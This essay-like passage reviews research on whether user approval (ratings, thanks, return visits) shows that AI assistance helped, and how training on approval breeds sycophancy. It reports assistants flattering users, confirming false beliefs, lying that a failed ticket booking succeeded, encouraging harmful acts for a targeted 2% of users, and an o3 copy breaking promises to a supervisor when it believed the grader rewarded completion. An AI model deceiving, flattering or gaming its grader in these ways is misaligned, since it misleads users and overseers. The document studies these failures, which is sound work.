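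| Signal | Who gives it, and when | What it is about | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The few users who click, usually soon after reading | One answer, or the conversation so far | Everyone who didn't click, the reason for the click, and whatever happens later |
| Choice between two answers | A user or a paid annotator, before acting on either answer | Which of the two seems better | Whether either is any good |
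| Follow-up message | A user who is still in the conversation | Often a particular fault or missing detail | Faults the user can't see, and users who gave up |
| Thanks | Users who are pleased or polite, often as they leave | The help, its manner, or the good will that seems to lie behind it | Whether the advice works |
| Return visit | Anyone who comes back, hours or months later | Nothing in particular | Why they came back, and people who no longer need help |

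Unlike ratings and thanks, return visits regularly come after the user has had time to try the advice. A *delayed judgement*, made once the user knows the consequences, would often be better evidence. But companies rarely find out whether a conversation helped with the problem that brought the user there, according to *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on designing assistants for long-term well-being.

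People also choose between answers they don't need. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Visitors go there to test the models, so they make more odd requests than people do in their daily work. Someone who asks for a sonnet about a toaster can prefer one of the two sonnets without needing either. Where there is a need, the better of two answers may still be bad. Tronto made the same point about nursing homes. If both versions of the assistant had praised the lunch business, the woman could not have chosen a critical answer.

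### What users write next

Ratings are scarce, but people often react to an answer in their next message. A user who asks the assistant to label a chart's axes is making a new request and also showing that the chart wasn't good enough. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), an early paper on such reactions, extracted more than 170,000 of them from real conversations. It has one category for praise and four for complaints: rephrasing the request, pointing out that the answer is wrong, explaining how to correct it, and asking for something it left out.

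Liu and his co-authors read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. In the later stages of a conversation, more than half of these messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. The small language model they used to find feedback automatically chose the right label for only about half of the messages.

The praise was also a poor guide to good help, since users can praise an assistant for doing something it should have refused to do. In the Chatbot Arena conversations, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from people who were trying to talk the model into something harmful and praised it to encourage it. In WildChat, where people mostly used a chatbot for everyday tasks, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests, so it may well have rewarded good work.

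Complaints seem more useful, though researchers disagree about how useful. When Liu and colleagues used them to produce better answers for training, the trained model improved on a test of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex tasks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that complaints are good evidence and that researchers have been judging the results badly.

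To show this, they took sound answers and had a model plant an error in each. For example, one answer explained how to delete inactive accounts from a database, and the altered version left out the condition about inactivity, so anyone who followed it would delete every account. Another model then revised each altered answer, either with a simulated user's complaint or without one. The complaint raised the share of errors repaired from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. When they repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the share rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

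They then looked at cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the fault, and asked a stronger model to pick the better revision. For the large model's answers to real users, it picked the repaired one only 34% of the time. That figure is rough, because human checkers often disagreed with the automatic test of whether a real fault had been fixed. The checkers agreed well with the test on planted errors, where the stronger model picked the repaired one in 54.6% of the large model's cases.

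Liu's data show a similar pattern. A preference model compared answers that took account of a user's complaint with answers written from scratch. It chose the answers that used the complaint 19% of the time when it wasn't given the complaint, and 48% of the time when it was. The user apparently knew something about the need that a judge couldn't infer from the request.

What the user knows may apply only to him. Don-Yehiya's group used a model to sort real complaints, and it classified slightly under half as ones that would apply to anyone who asked the same question. The rest were more like the complaint of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. The recipe he got was correct but didn't suit him. In Tronto's terms, his message reveals a need that nobody had noticed, which is what she wants carers to look out for.

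But users can complain only about faults they notice, and only if they stay. The woman who got the praise had no complaint, and the woman who gave the arithmetic a low rating closed the window without saying whether she objected to the numbers or the tone.

### Thanks

Noddings doesn't require the cared-for to be grateful, and there are good reasons not to treat gratitude as proof that help succeeded. Telech (2026) explains in *Gratitude's Fitting Growth* that people are grateful for being benefited out of good will, not for the benefit alone. A farmer is glad when it rains after a drought, but he has nobody to thank. So someone who sincerely thanks a helper is responding partly to the motives he thinks she has. A user who thanks an assistant may be responding to a warm manner that he takes for good will, or he may just be polite, as when people thank bus drivers.

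People can also give thanks because they feel they have to. *Challenging the Need for Gratitude* (Galvin, 2004) compared paid and unpaid care for disabled people. Its participants, from Australia, New Zealand, the United States and the United Kingdom, had described their feelings of loss on becoming disabled. Those who relied on the goodwill of others commonly felt shame and frustration about needs that would never go away. Gratitude may be a comfortable response to kindness for a non-disabled person, but Galvin describes it as potentially "an unbearable state of perpetual obligation" for a disabled one. Galvin blames the lack of services that would have freed people from having to be grateful.

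Suppose a man's sister washes him every morning without pay. He thanks her each time, because he would be in serious trouble if she stopped. If she starts to handle him roughly, he may thank her more carefully than before. His thanks show how much he depends on her, and he would give them whether she washed him well or badly.

Kittay prefers gracious acceptance to gratitude. The man can accept his sister's help graciously by cooperating with her and not belittling what she does, without treating each wash as a favour he must repay. This seems fairer to ask of someone who needs help every day. Thanking her wouldn't demean him, though, if she acts partly from kindness, does him real good and treats him with respect. An observer who hears only the "thank you" can't tell whether his gratitude is demeaning.

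An ordinary assistant won't stop helping users who are rude, so dependence should distort their thanks less than it distorts this man's. They can still be mistaken about what they are thanking it for.

### Satisfied users with false beliefs

The largest body of evidence on such mistakes comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, the assistant made by the company Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They wanted to know how often an assistant leaves people less in charge of their own lives. By their definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* insofar as:

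1. he is wrong about the facts,
2. his judgements of what is good or right don't reflect what he himself values, or
3. what he does, or what others do on his behalf, goes against his values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the land is scrub when endangered species live there. It might pressure him into ranking economic needs above a forest he cares about. Or he might know the facts and his own mind, but be short of time and submit a public comment the assistant drafted that doesn't express his view.

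A transcript seldom reveals what a person values or what he does afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead the user to adopt a false belief, or to judge or act against his own values. There is potential for reality distortion when the assistant confirms a dubious belief, for value-judgement distortion when the user hands moral judgements over to it, and for action distortion when he hands over decisions or actions that involve his values. The potential is *actualized* when one of these outcomes occurs. The researchers looked for signs of this in the conversation, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

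Potential in this sense isn't yet harm. A doctor has it too, because she controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what he understands about his illness. Whether she disempowers him depends on how she uses that control.

Language models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. On a test set, over 95% of the main model's severity ratings fell within one level of a human's. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the severe kinds, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Actualized reality distortion appeared in 0.048% and actualized action distortion in 0.018%. The researchers found no actualized value-judgement distortion in this sample. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a decision often don't return to tell the assistant.

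Some of the misled users thanked the assistant. In one group of about 50 cases, people had come to believe in elaborate plots, such as surveillance by intelligence agencies. The study's summary represents their messages with phrases like "you've opened my eyes" and "thank you for saving the day Claude". A model wrote these phrases as illustrations to protect privacy, and the authors warn that such summaries aren't always faithful. Users in this group ended relationships and sent confrontational messages, and some lost money or got into legal trouble. Most went on believing what the assistant had confirmed.

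In another group of about the same size, users sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that the assistant had written or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once. They felt the words weren't theirs, and the messages often led to a quarrel or a rejection.

The study then examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share was also above average where users had actually adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average where value-judgement or action distortion had actually occurred.

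The method partly explains why people appear to give bad ratings once they find out that help has harmed them. The classifiers often recognised a distorted action by the user's regret, and someone who has just written that he regrets taking the advice is likely to click thumbs-down. Similarly, an enthusiastic message was one of the signs that a user had adopted a false belief, so high ratings are likely in those cases. The ratings do establish that misled people can be very satisfied, but they can't show how often a user who acts on bad advice comes to realise it.

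The high ratings for conversations with only the potential for disempowerment don't have this problem, but they may have a more innocent explanation. A man who asks for the exact wording of a difficult letter to his brother, and gets it, may be right to be pleased. The researchers allow that people may simply like to defer. They also note that each rating applied to a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, which matters for the study's finding that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations during 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed, or the users, or only the sort of user who leaves a rating.

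If users' ratings favour such conversations, a preference model might learn to favour them too. To test whether one did, the researchers generated 3,600 situations in which a user invites the assistant to take over, for example by asking it to confirm a claim, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude wrote 32 replies to each, and a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, chose among them. The chosen reply reflects the preference model's preferences more strongly when there are more replies to choose from, so if the model favoured disempowering replies, they should have been chosen more often as the number of replies grew.

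Such replies didn't become more common, but they didn't become much rarer either. The preference model was close to neutral, which is better than the raw ratings suggest but worse than one might hope of a system trained for honesty. The test used artificial situations, and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, sometimes classifying near-identical advice differently because one version added "but you know best".

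### After a quarrel

Observing conversations can't establish that flattery causes approval, because people who want flattery may also be generous with their ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

They first measured how often 11 widely used models affirm what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

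In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. Half of them talked to a model that affirmed what they had done, and the rest to one that did not. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this inclination and the greater trust, but the experiment did not measure whether people actually used the model again.

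The other two experiments gave 1,605 people a made-up dilemma based on Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The effects on participants' judgement were larger. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75% of those written after a critical answer contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after an affirming one. Participants who believed a human had written the advice trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI, but the flattery swayed both groups about equally.

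The experiment with real quarrels was the only one in which nobody checked who had been at fault, so some participants may have deserved the support they got. None of the experiments had a neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to take "neutral" answers as approval. The experiments therefore compared an assistant that sides with the user to one that criticises him, and part of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of criticism. Given that, a 9% difference in rated quality is fairly small, and people rated honest criticism lower without rejecting it.

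The more troubling result for reception, though, is that the advice changed the judgement people would use to evaluate it. Someone who leaves a conversation surer that he was right has more reason to think the conversation went well. Participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". The woman with the lunch business would at least discover her mistake when her savings ran out, but a man who never apologises to his sister may just conclude over the years that she is cold. His sister might judge the advice differently, but the approval signals don't include her opinion.

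### Advice that people follow

Following an assistant's advice seems to be stronger evidence that help succeeded than a click, because it takes some effort and perhaps some risk. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial to see how often people follow such advice and whether it makes them feel better.

A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for 20 minutes each. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers varied the model's instructions so that some participants got more concrete advice, some got advice that drew on principles from psychological therapy, and some talked to a model that had their personal details. A control group chatted about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported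 what they had done and how they felt.

Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% reported following the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, apparently because GPT-4o gives advice even on subjects like gardening. Access to personal details raised the rate among those who discussed a problem from 73.6% to 77.7%, and nothing else in the instructions made a reliable difference. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

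Their well-being didn't benefit compared with the control group's. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. The difference had gone by the follow-up. The researchers also asked people directly whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but the gap was just as large for advice about hobbies.

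That last result is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on users' reports. People who followed the advice reported more benefit, and their well-being scores also improved more. A company that surveyed only the people who sought advice could have concluded that the advice was working. With a control group, it looks just as likely that people who follow suggestions are more willing to make changes, or to say that things have improved.

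The trial doesn't show that the advice was useless. Everyone in it talked to an AI, so Luettgau and colleagues can't compare getting advice with having no conversation. Participants reported their own behaviour and had only one conversation each, with a filter to remove harmful replies. Well-being is also a narrow test of success. A man who follows advice to have a mole examined may gain ten years of life without feeling happier three weeks later. Tronto would ask whether each person's need was met, which an average score can't show.

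People do not follow advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. But exploratory analysis in Luettgau's trial linked flattery to a higher rate of following advice, so both an assistant's reasons and its compliments may persuade people.

### Why people come back

Return visits are easy to count but hard to interpret. People may go back to a mechanic because he does good work or because he never quite fixes the car. A physiotherapist, meanwhile, hopes her patients will recover and no longer need to come back.

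Some people return because an assistant makes them feel more capable. This was a consistent theme among 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. They linked long use with feeling more able to act for themselves, which often mattered more to them than their doubts about the chatbot's accuracy. The feeling may be justified. A shopkeeper who can finally write a firm letter to a supplier has gained something, even if the assistant gets a date wrong. But she may also be overestimating her own ability, and may find out only when she has to write a letter without the assistant.

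In other cases, frequent use is a sign that something has gone wrong. Sharma and colleagues describe people who consulted Claude before almost everything they did, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first. Many had little other support, or had dismissed the support they had. If daily use were taken as a measure of satisfaction, they would rank among Claude's most satisfied users.

If people notice that an assistant flatters them and dislike it, they should at least return less often, and some do notice. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. Many users had become suspicious of stock phrases, such as praise for a "phenomenal question". Others tested the assistant. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed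 deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported every one. Some pretended to be somebody else to see whether the assistant would change sides. People also compared its answers with those of other assistants or earlier versions, and watched for contradictions when they reworded a question.

These are sensible methods, and the woman with the lunch business could have used any of them. But people who post about flattery have already noticed it, so we can't tell from the forum how many users do. Cheng's participants, who called the flattering model fair, weren't looking for flattery. Gushing praise for a routine question also seems easier to spot than agreement about a user's own quarrel, where he already believes what the assistant tells him.

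Some users want affirmation and believe it does them good. In Noshin and colleagues' material, these included people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. Someone whom nobody has encouraged for months may need encouragement more than an accurate assessment of his poems, and his thumbs-up could then reflect a need that the assistant met. Other users of the same forum described becoming dependent on this kind of validation, and they would have given the same thumbs-up.

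### When approval is good evidence

Approval tracks benefit best when users can soon check the result themselves. Anderson and colleagues give as examples an answer that follows instructions, a clear explanation and computer code that works. They contrast these with relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where what people want to hear often differs from what would serve them best. The Claude study's findings fit this division. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

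Even with code, the user has to be able to recognise a fault. A database command that deletes every account runs without an error. A programmer who reads it carefully will complain, but a beginner may thank the assistant and only later discover that the accounts are gone. An explanation can likewise seem clear and be false. Users are protected by being able to test the answer against something other than the assistant's confidence, and the subject matters only because some subjects make this easier.

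The same person can be a good judge of one answer and a poor judge of the next. The woman who thanked the assistant for its praise came back the following day for help with a logo. She can tell whether she likes a logo, so a thumbs-up would be good evidence that this help had succeeded. A thumbs-up for the praise would not have shown that she was going to lose $2 on every lunch.

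## How training on approval produces sycophancy and engagement-seeking

When a patient smiles at the nurse who has moved his pillow, the smile may both inform and sustain her, as in Noddings's account. But she wants him to be comfortable, so if she knows he smiles at everybody, she can discount the smile and ask about his neck.

When a company uses a thumbs-up as a reward, training makes the answers that received one more likely, whether people liked them for being right or for being pleasant. Over many rounds, habits that bring approval become much more common than others, even if the assistant doesn't want approval or register it.

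Approval shapes people in this way too. A comedian drops the jokes that get no laughs, and Barbara, the girl who read her teacher's face instead of the coloured rods, had learned what pleased teachers. But most carers also have their own view of what the other person needs, which can help them notice when they start seeking approval instead. In training, only the company's other reward signals can provide that check.

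### How a small preference grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate how much agreement this process adds. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a user's false belief, and consider an idealised form of training that maximises reward while limiting how far the assistant drifts from the original model. A number, β, sets the balance between the two. At β = 0 the assistant doesn't change, and as β increases, training pushes harder for reward.

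The ideal solution multiplies the original model's probability of giving each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The term exp(βr) is e, roughly 2.72, raised to the power βr, so it grows very fast as βr increases.

Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds. The original model agrees with him 20% of the time and corrects him the other 80%. The preference model gives agreement a reward of 1.0 and correction 0.5.

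| β | Weight of agreement | Weight of correction | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.2 × e² = 1.48 | 0.8 × e = 2.17 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.2 × e⁴ = 10.92 | 0.8 × e² = 5.91 | 65% |

Correction was four times as likely as agreement at first, and training erased that lead even though the preference model never gave correction a bad score. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by about 1.65. The rewards here are invented, and real training only approximates the formula, because preference models learn from limited data and the algorithms don't quite reach the ideal solution.

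For any behaviour and any set of rewards, the change in how often the behaviour occurs equals its covariance with the weight exp(βr) across the original model's answers, divided by the average weight. Covariance measures whether two things tend to be high together, so agreement grows exactly when agreeing answers have larger weights on average. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average weights of answers with and without it, where p is how often it occurred originally. At β = 2 in the example, the change is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.39 − 2.72) ÷ 3.65, or about 0.20, which is the rise from 20% to 40%.

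Because of the factor p(1 − p), an assistant that knows the facts well has little agreement to amplify. If it started out agreeing with the user only 1% of the time, it would agree about 7% of the time at β = 4.

When β is small, the condition is simpler: agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. When β is larger, the average can be a poor guide, because exp(βr) gives much more weight to the highest scores. In one hypothetical case, corrections always score 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers are clumsy and score 0.3, and the tenth is so charming that it scores 1.5. Agreeing answers have the lower average, and at β = 0.5 their share falls slightly, to just under 20%. At β = 4 it rises to 59%. A company that tested its preference model only on typical answers could therefore miss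 the rare flattering ones that training will reinforce.

### Where the gap comes from

The reward gap can come only from people's choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Preference models usually turn such choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. The gap of 0.5 in the example would mean that people chose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time, so a fairly slight bias could cause a rise from 20% to 65%.

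A majority for agreement doesn't always make the reward favour agreement, because the reward depends on the average of the log-odds. If raters prefer agreement by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten and reject it by 95 to 5 in the tenth, the strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences and the reward favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Agreeing can seem kinder to the user, and a rater who shares the user's misconception will think the agreeing answer is right. Shared misconceptions should matter most when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on those judgements produces more sycophancy than training on the judgements of independent raters. An independent annotator who reads the lunch-delivery plan, for example, has no savings in it and so no reason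 to hope the numbers work. This complicates any attempt to bring training closer to reception, since the help is for the person who asked.

Direct evidence of the bias is weaker than is usually suggested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded answers in three human preference datasets for how far they validated the user. The preferred answer was more often the more validating one than the less validating one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from crowdworkers playing the part of users, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in a dataset from annotators in five countries. The margin was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement. But when users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in the crowdworker dataset. That fits the conjecture, though the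 datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often preference models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, then had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available preference models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

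The researchers then had an assistant write several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the scores favoured agreement and fell on the others. Over the whole set, the assistant was more sycophantic after full preference training than before it.

Picking the best of several candidates depends only on how the preference model ranks them, so even a tiny gap in scores can matter. In the antibiotics example, the best of eight would agree with the user whenever at least one of the eight did, which would happen 83% of the time.

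As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the assistant agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement at its original rate, and they prove that no other way of preventing an increase would change the trained assistant less. In the example, the penalty is 0.5, the size of the gap, so agreement and correction earn the same reward. This keeps agreement from rising above 20%, however large β becomes, but does not reduce it.

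They haven't tried this penalty in training, and it requires a program that can detect agreement and identify false beliefs. The penalty might miss praise for the lunch business, because the woman only asked, "What do you think?" Penalizing justified agreement as well could make an assistant stubborn. According to *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), suppressing users' influence can make a model less reliable if it stops changing its answers when there are good reasons to.

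### Sycophancy before preference training

Most sycophancy may begin before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After the models were trained on prepared questions and answers, their scores on three measures of sycophancy were already at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

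In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different things. Some tested whether a model defers to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Models trained only to predict text already did this, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Other studies tested whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Models without further training mostly kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every version with further training gave in more often. If the user named a different answer, most of these versions switched to it nearly as readily when they had been confident as when they had been unsure.

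Even this tendency to give in didn't always come from preference training. In one family of models, it was strongest just before preference training, which then reduced it. In another, it grew at every stage of training.

These findings count against treating approval as the main source of sycophancy. They don't contradict the covariance result, which describes how training changes sycophancy a model already has and allows for a decrease. Approval could still have an indirect influence. OpenAI's prepared answers come from people or existing models, and a new model can copy a manner that an existing model learned from approval, without receiving a thumbs-up itself. Yang and colleagues' models also learned from published data, so their results don't cover a company that trains models on its own users' reactions.

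### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

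Before release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

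In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In a fuller account later that week, it was more cautious about the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI didn't report how the same update would have behaved without that data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the data contributed.

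OpenAI rewarded the model for users' approval, then relied on users' approval to test it, so the testing went wrong in much the same way as the training. If people like flattery, such a test will favour it and can't reveal the mistake. The expert testers were useful because they judged something other than whether users liked the model.

Users' choices may have shaped GPT-4o well before April. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, as quoted in one reader's online notes, describes a method that drew on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on this method did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model, and engineers kept using the method although some staff had warned against overusing it.

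Some people remained attached to GPT-4o long after the rollback. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day. One of them wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". That is a strong report of feeling cared for by a model that OpenAI had trained partly on what users liked.

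### Training on users' reactions

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had explored the harm that training on user feedback could do by training small models on the reactions of simulated users, played by other language models. In some conversations, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it for themselves, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In others, users who wanted to take drugs or steal approved of encouragement, so it learned to encourage them.

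Harm could also stay hidden in a small minority of conversations. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and still treated everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity looked the same as before training. Some attempts to fix the behaviour made it subtler. After the researchers removed conversations that another model judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about tickets and started discouraging people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

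Williams and colleagues designed these situations so that bad answers would earn approval. Their results show what a model can learn from users who reward bad answers, but not how common those users are.

Meta has since tested a version of this training on real people, with milder results. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which answers would receive a heart, and used its scores as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the ordinary assistant, while its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version that gave hearts less weight received 9.7% more, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

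The assistants became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also started saying goodbye. Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The assistant trained with the most emphasis on hearts used the word four times as often as the ordinary version, and sometimes repeated it turn after turn to a user who was still there. The people who gave those hearts were presumably grateful for something earlier in the conversation, but training reinforced the goodbye instead.

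Han and colleagues could spot this habit because it was so silly. They also found that their heart-predicting model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and a false answer in a warm tone is harder to notice than a misplaced farewell.

### Learning what the grader wants

The assistant that said goodbye had picked up a habit that happened to earn hearts. A more capable model could learn to work out what its grader wants and supply it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and measures it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Barbara got her fraction right by working out what was wanted, and someone who saw only her answer would have thought she understood fractions.

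To tell reward-seeking from good intentions, the researchers changed what a model believed. They took copies of o3, an older OpenAI model, from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained each copy further on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One set described an automated grader that rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another set swapped the two preferences. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

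The late copy broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. During training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

This grader was an automated system for marking code, so the result doesn't show that training on users' ratings has the same effect. The copies were also not finished products, and the trend was weaker on some other coding tasks. But if a model did learn to treat users as graders, it could be frank with those who seemed to reward frankness and flatter the rest, and both groups would rate it well. Training on those ratings couldn't correct this, because a model that tracks approval well earns the same reward as one that is trying to help.

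### Continued use as a goal

Approval and engagement can conflict. Meta's heart-trained assistants asked about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary version and tended to close conversations, which a company trying to keep people talking would not want. An engagement-seeking assistant might instead end every answer with a question, or hold back its best suggestion until the user asked again.

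Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when the user would be better off with less. A company that charges for each message earns money from every extra question. Under a flat monthly fee, heavy use adds to the company's costs, and it mainly needs customers to renew. Even then, a subscriber who got one excellent answer in March may cancel in April, so the company has a reason to make the assistant part of her daily routine.

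Companies do have such targets. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that ChatGPT fell short of OpenAI's goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that the company had trouble keeping subscribers. That doesn't show that anyone trained ChatGPT to prolong conversations, since a company can also attract and keep users by making its product better or cheaper.

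Meta's research comes closer to showing a link between retention and training. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their reward partly because hearts predicted retention, which they measured by whether a new user was still active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the rate at which a user gave hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for the same rise in thumbs-up. The researchers treated retention as a sign of satisfaction, so their reward was partly a proxy for continued use. They found retention hard to predict from individual answers but named it among the signals that future training might use.

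User retention can influence an assistant even if it isn't used in training. If a company tries five versions on small groups of users and releases the one people use most, it has selected for engagement, even though training didn't reward engagement. OpenAI hasn't said how much usage patterns count in its own trials.

Companies say they optimise for broader goals. OpenAI says that when it chooses reward signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published principles for model behaviour, and whether users like them. It says ChatGPT's goal is to help people explore ideas, make decisions or envision possibilities. Han and colleagues write of utility, delight and trust. Time spent does not appear in these statements. OpenAI also promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but its promise leaves open how it would measure that.

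### What approval taught assistants to do well

Training on approval has also done much good. Anderson and colleagues want assistants to aim at long-term well-being, but they begin by granting that language models are useful because people taught them to give us what we want. Raters preferred answers that followed instructions and explained things clearly, so assistants learned to do both. This is progress for anyone who wants an assistant to respond to expressed needs.

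Approval and good help also often go together. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were generally correlated, even though optimising heavily for hearts reduced helpfulness. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, the preference models favoured correction on most questions, and choosing the highest-scoring answers made the assistant more truthful on those questions.

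Automated judges can have the same bias as people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on the scores of an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, but a company might well want the same values in an assistant.

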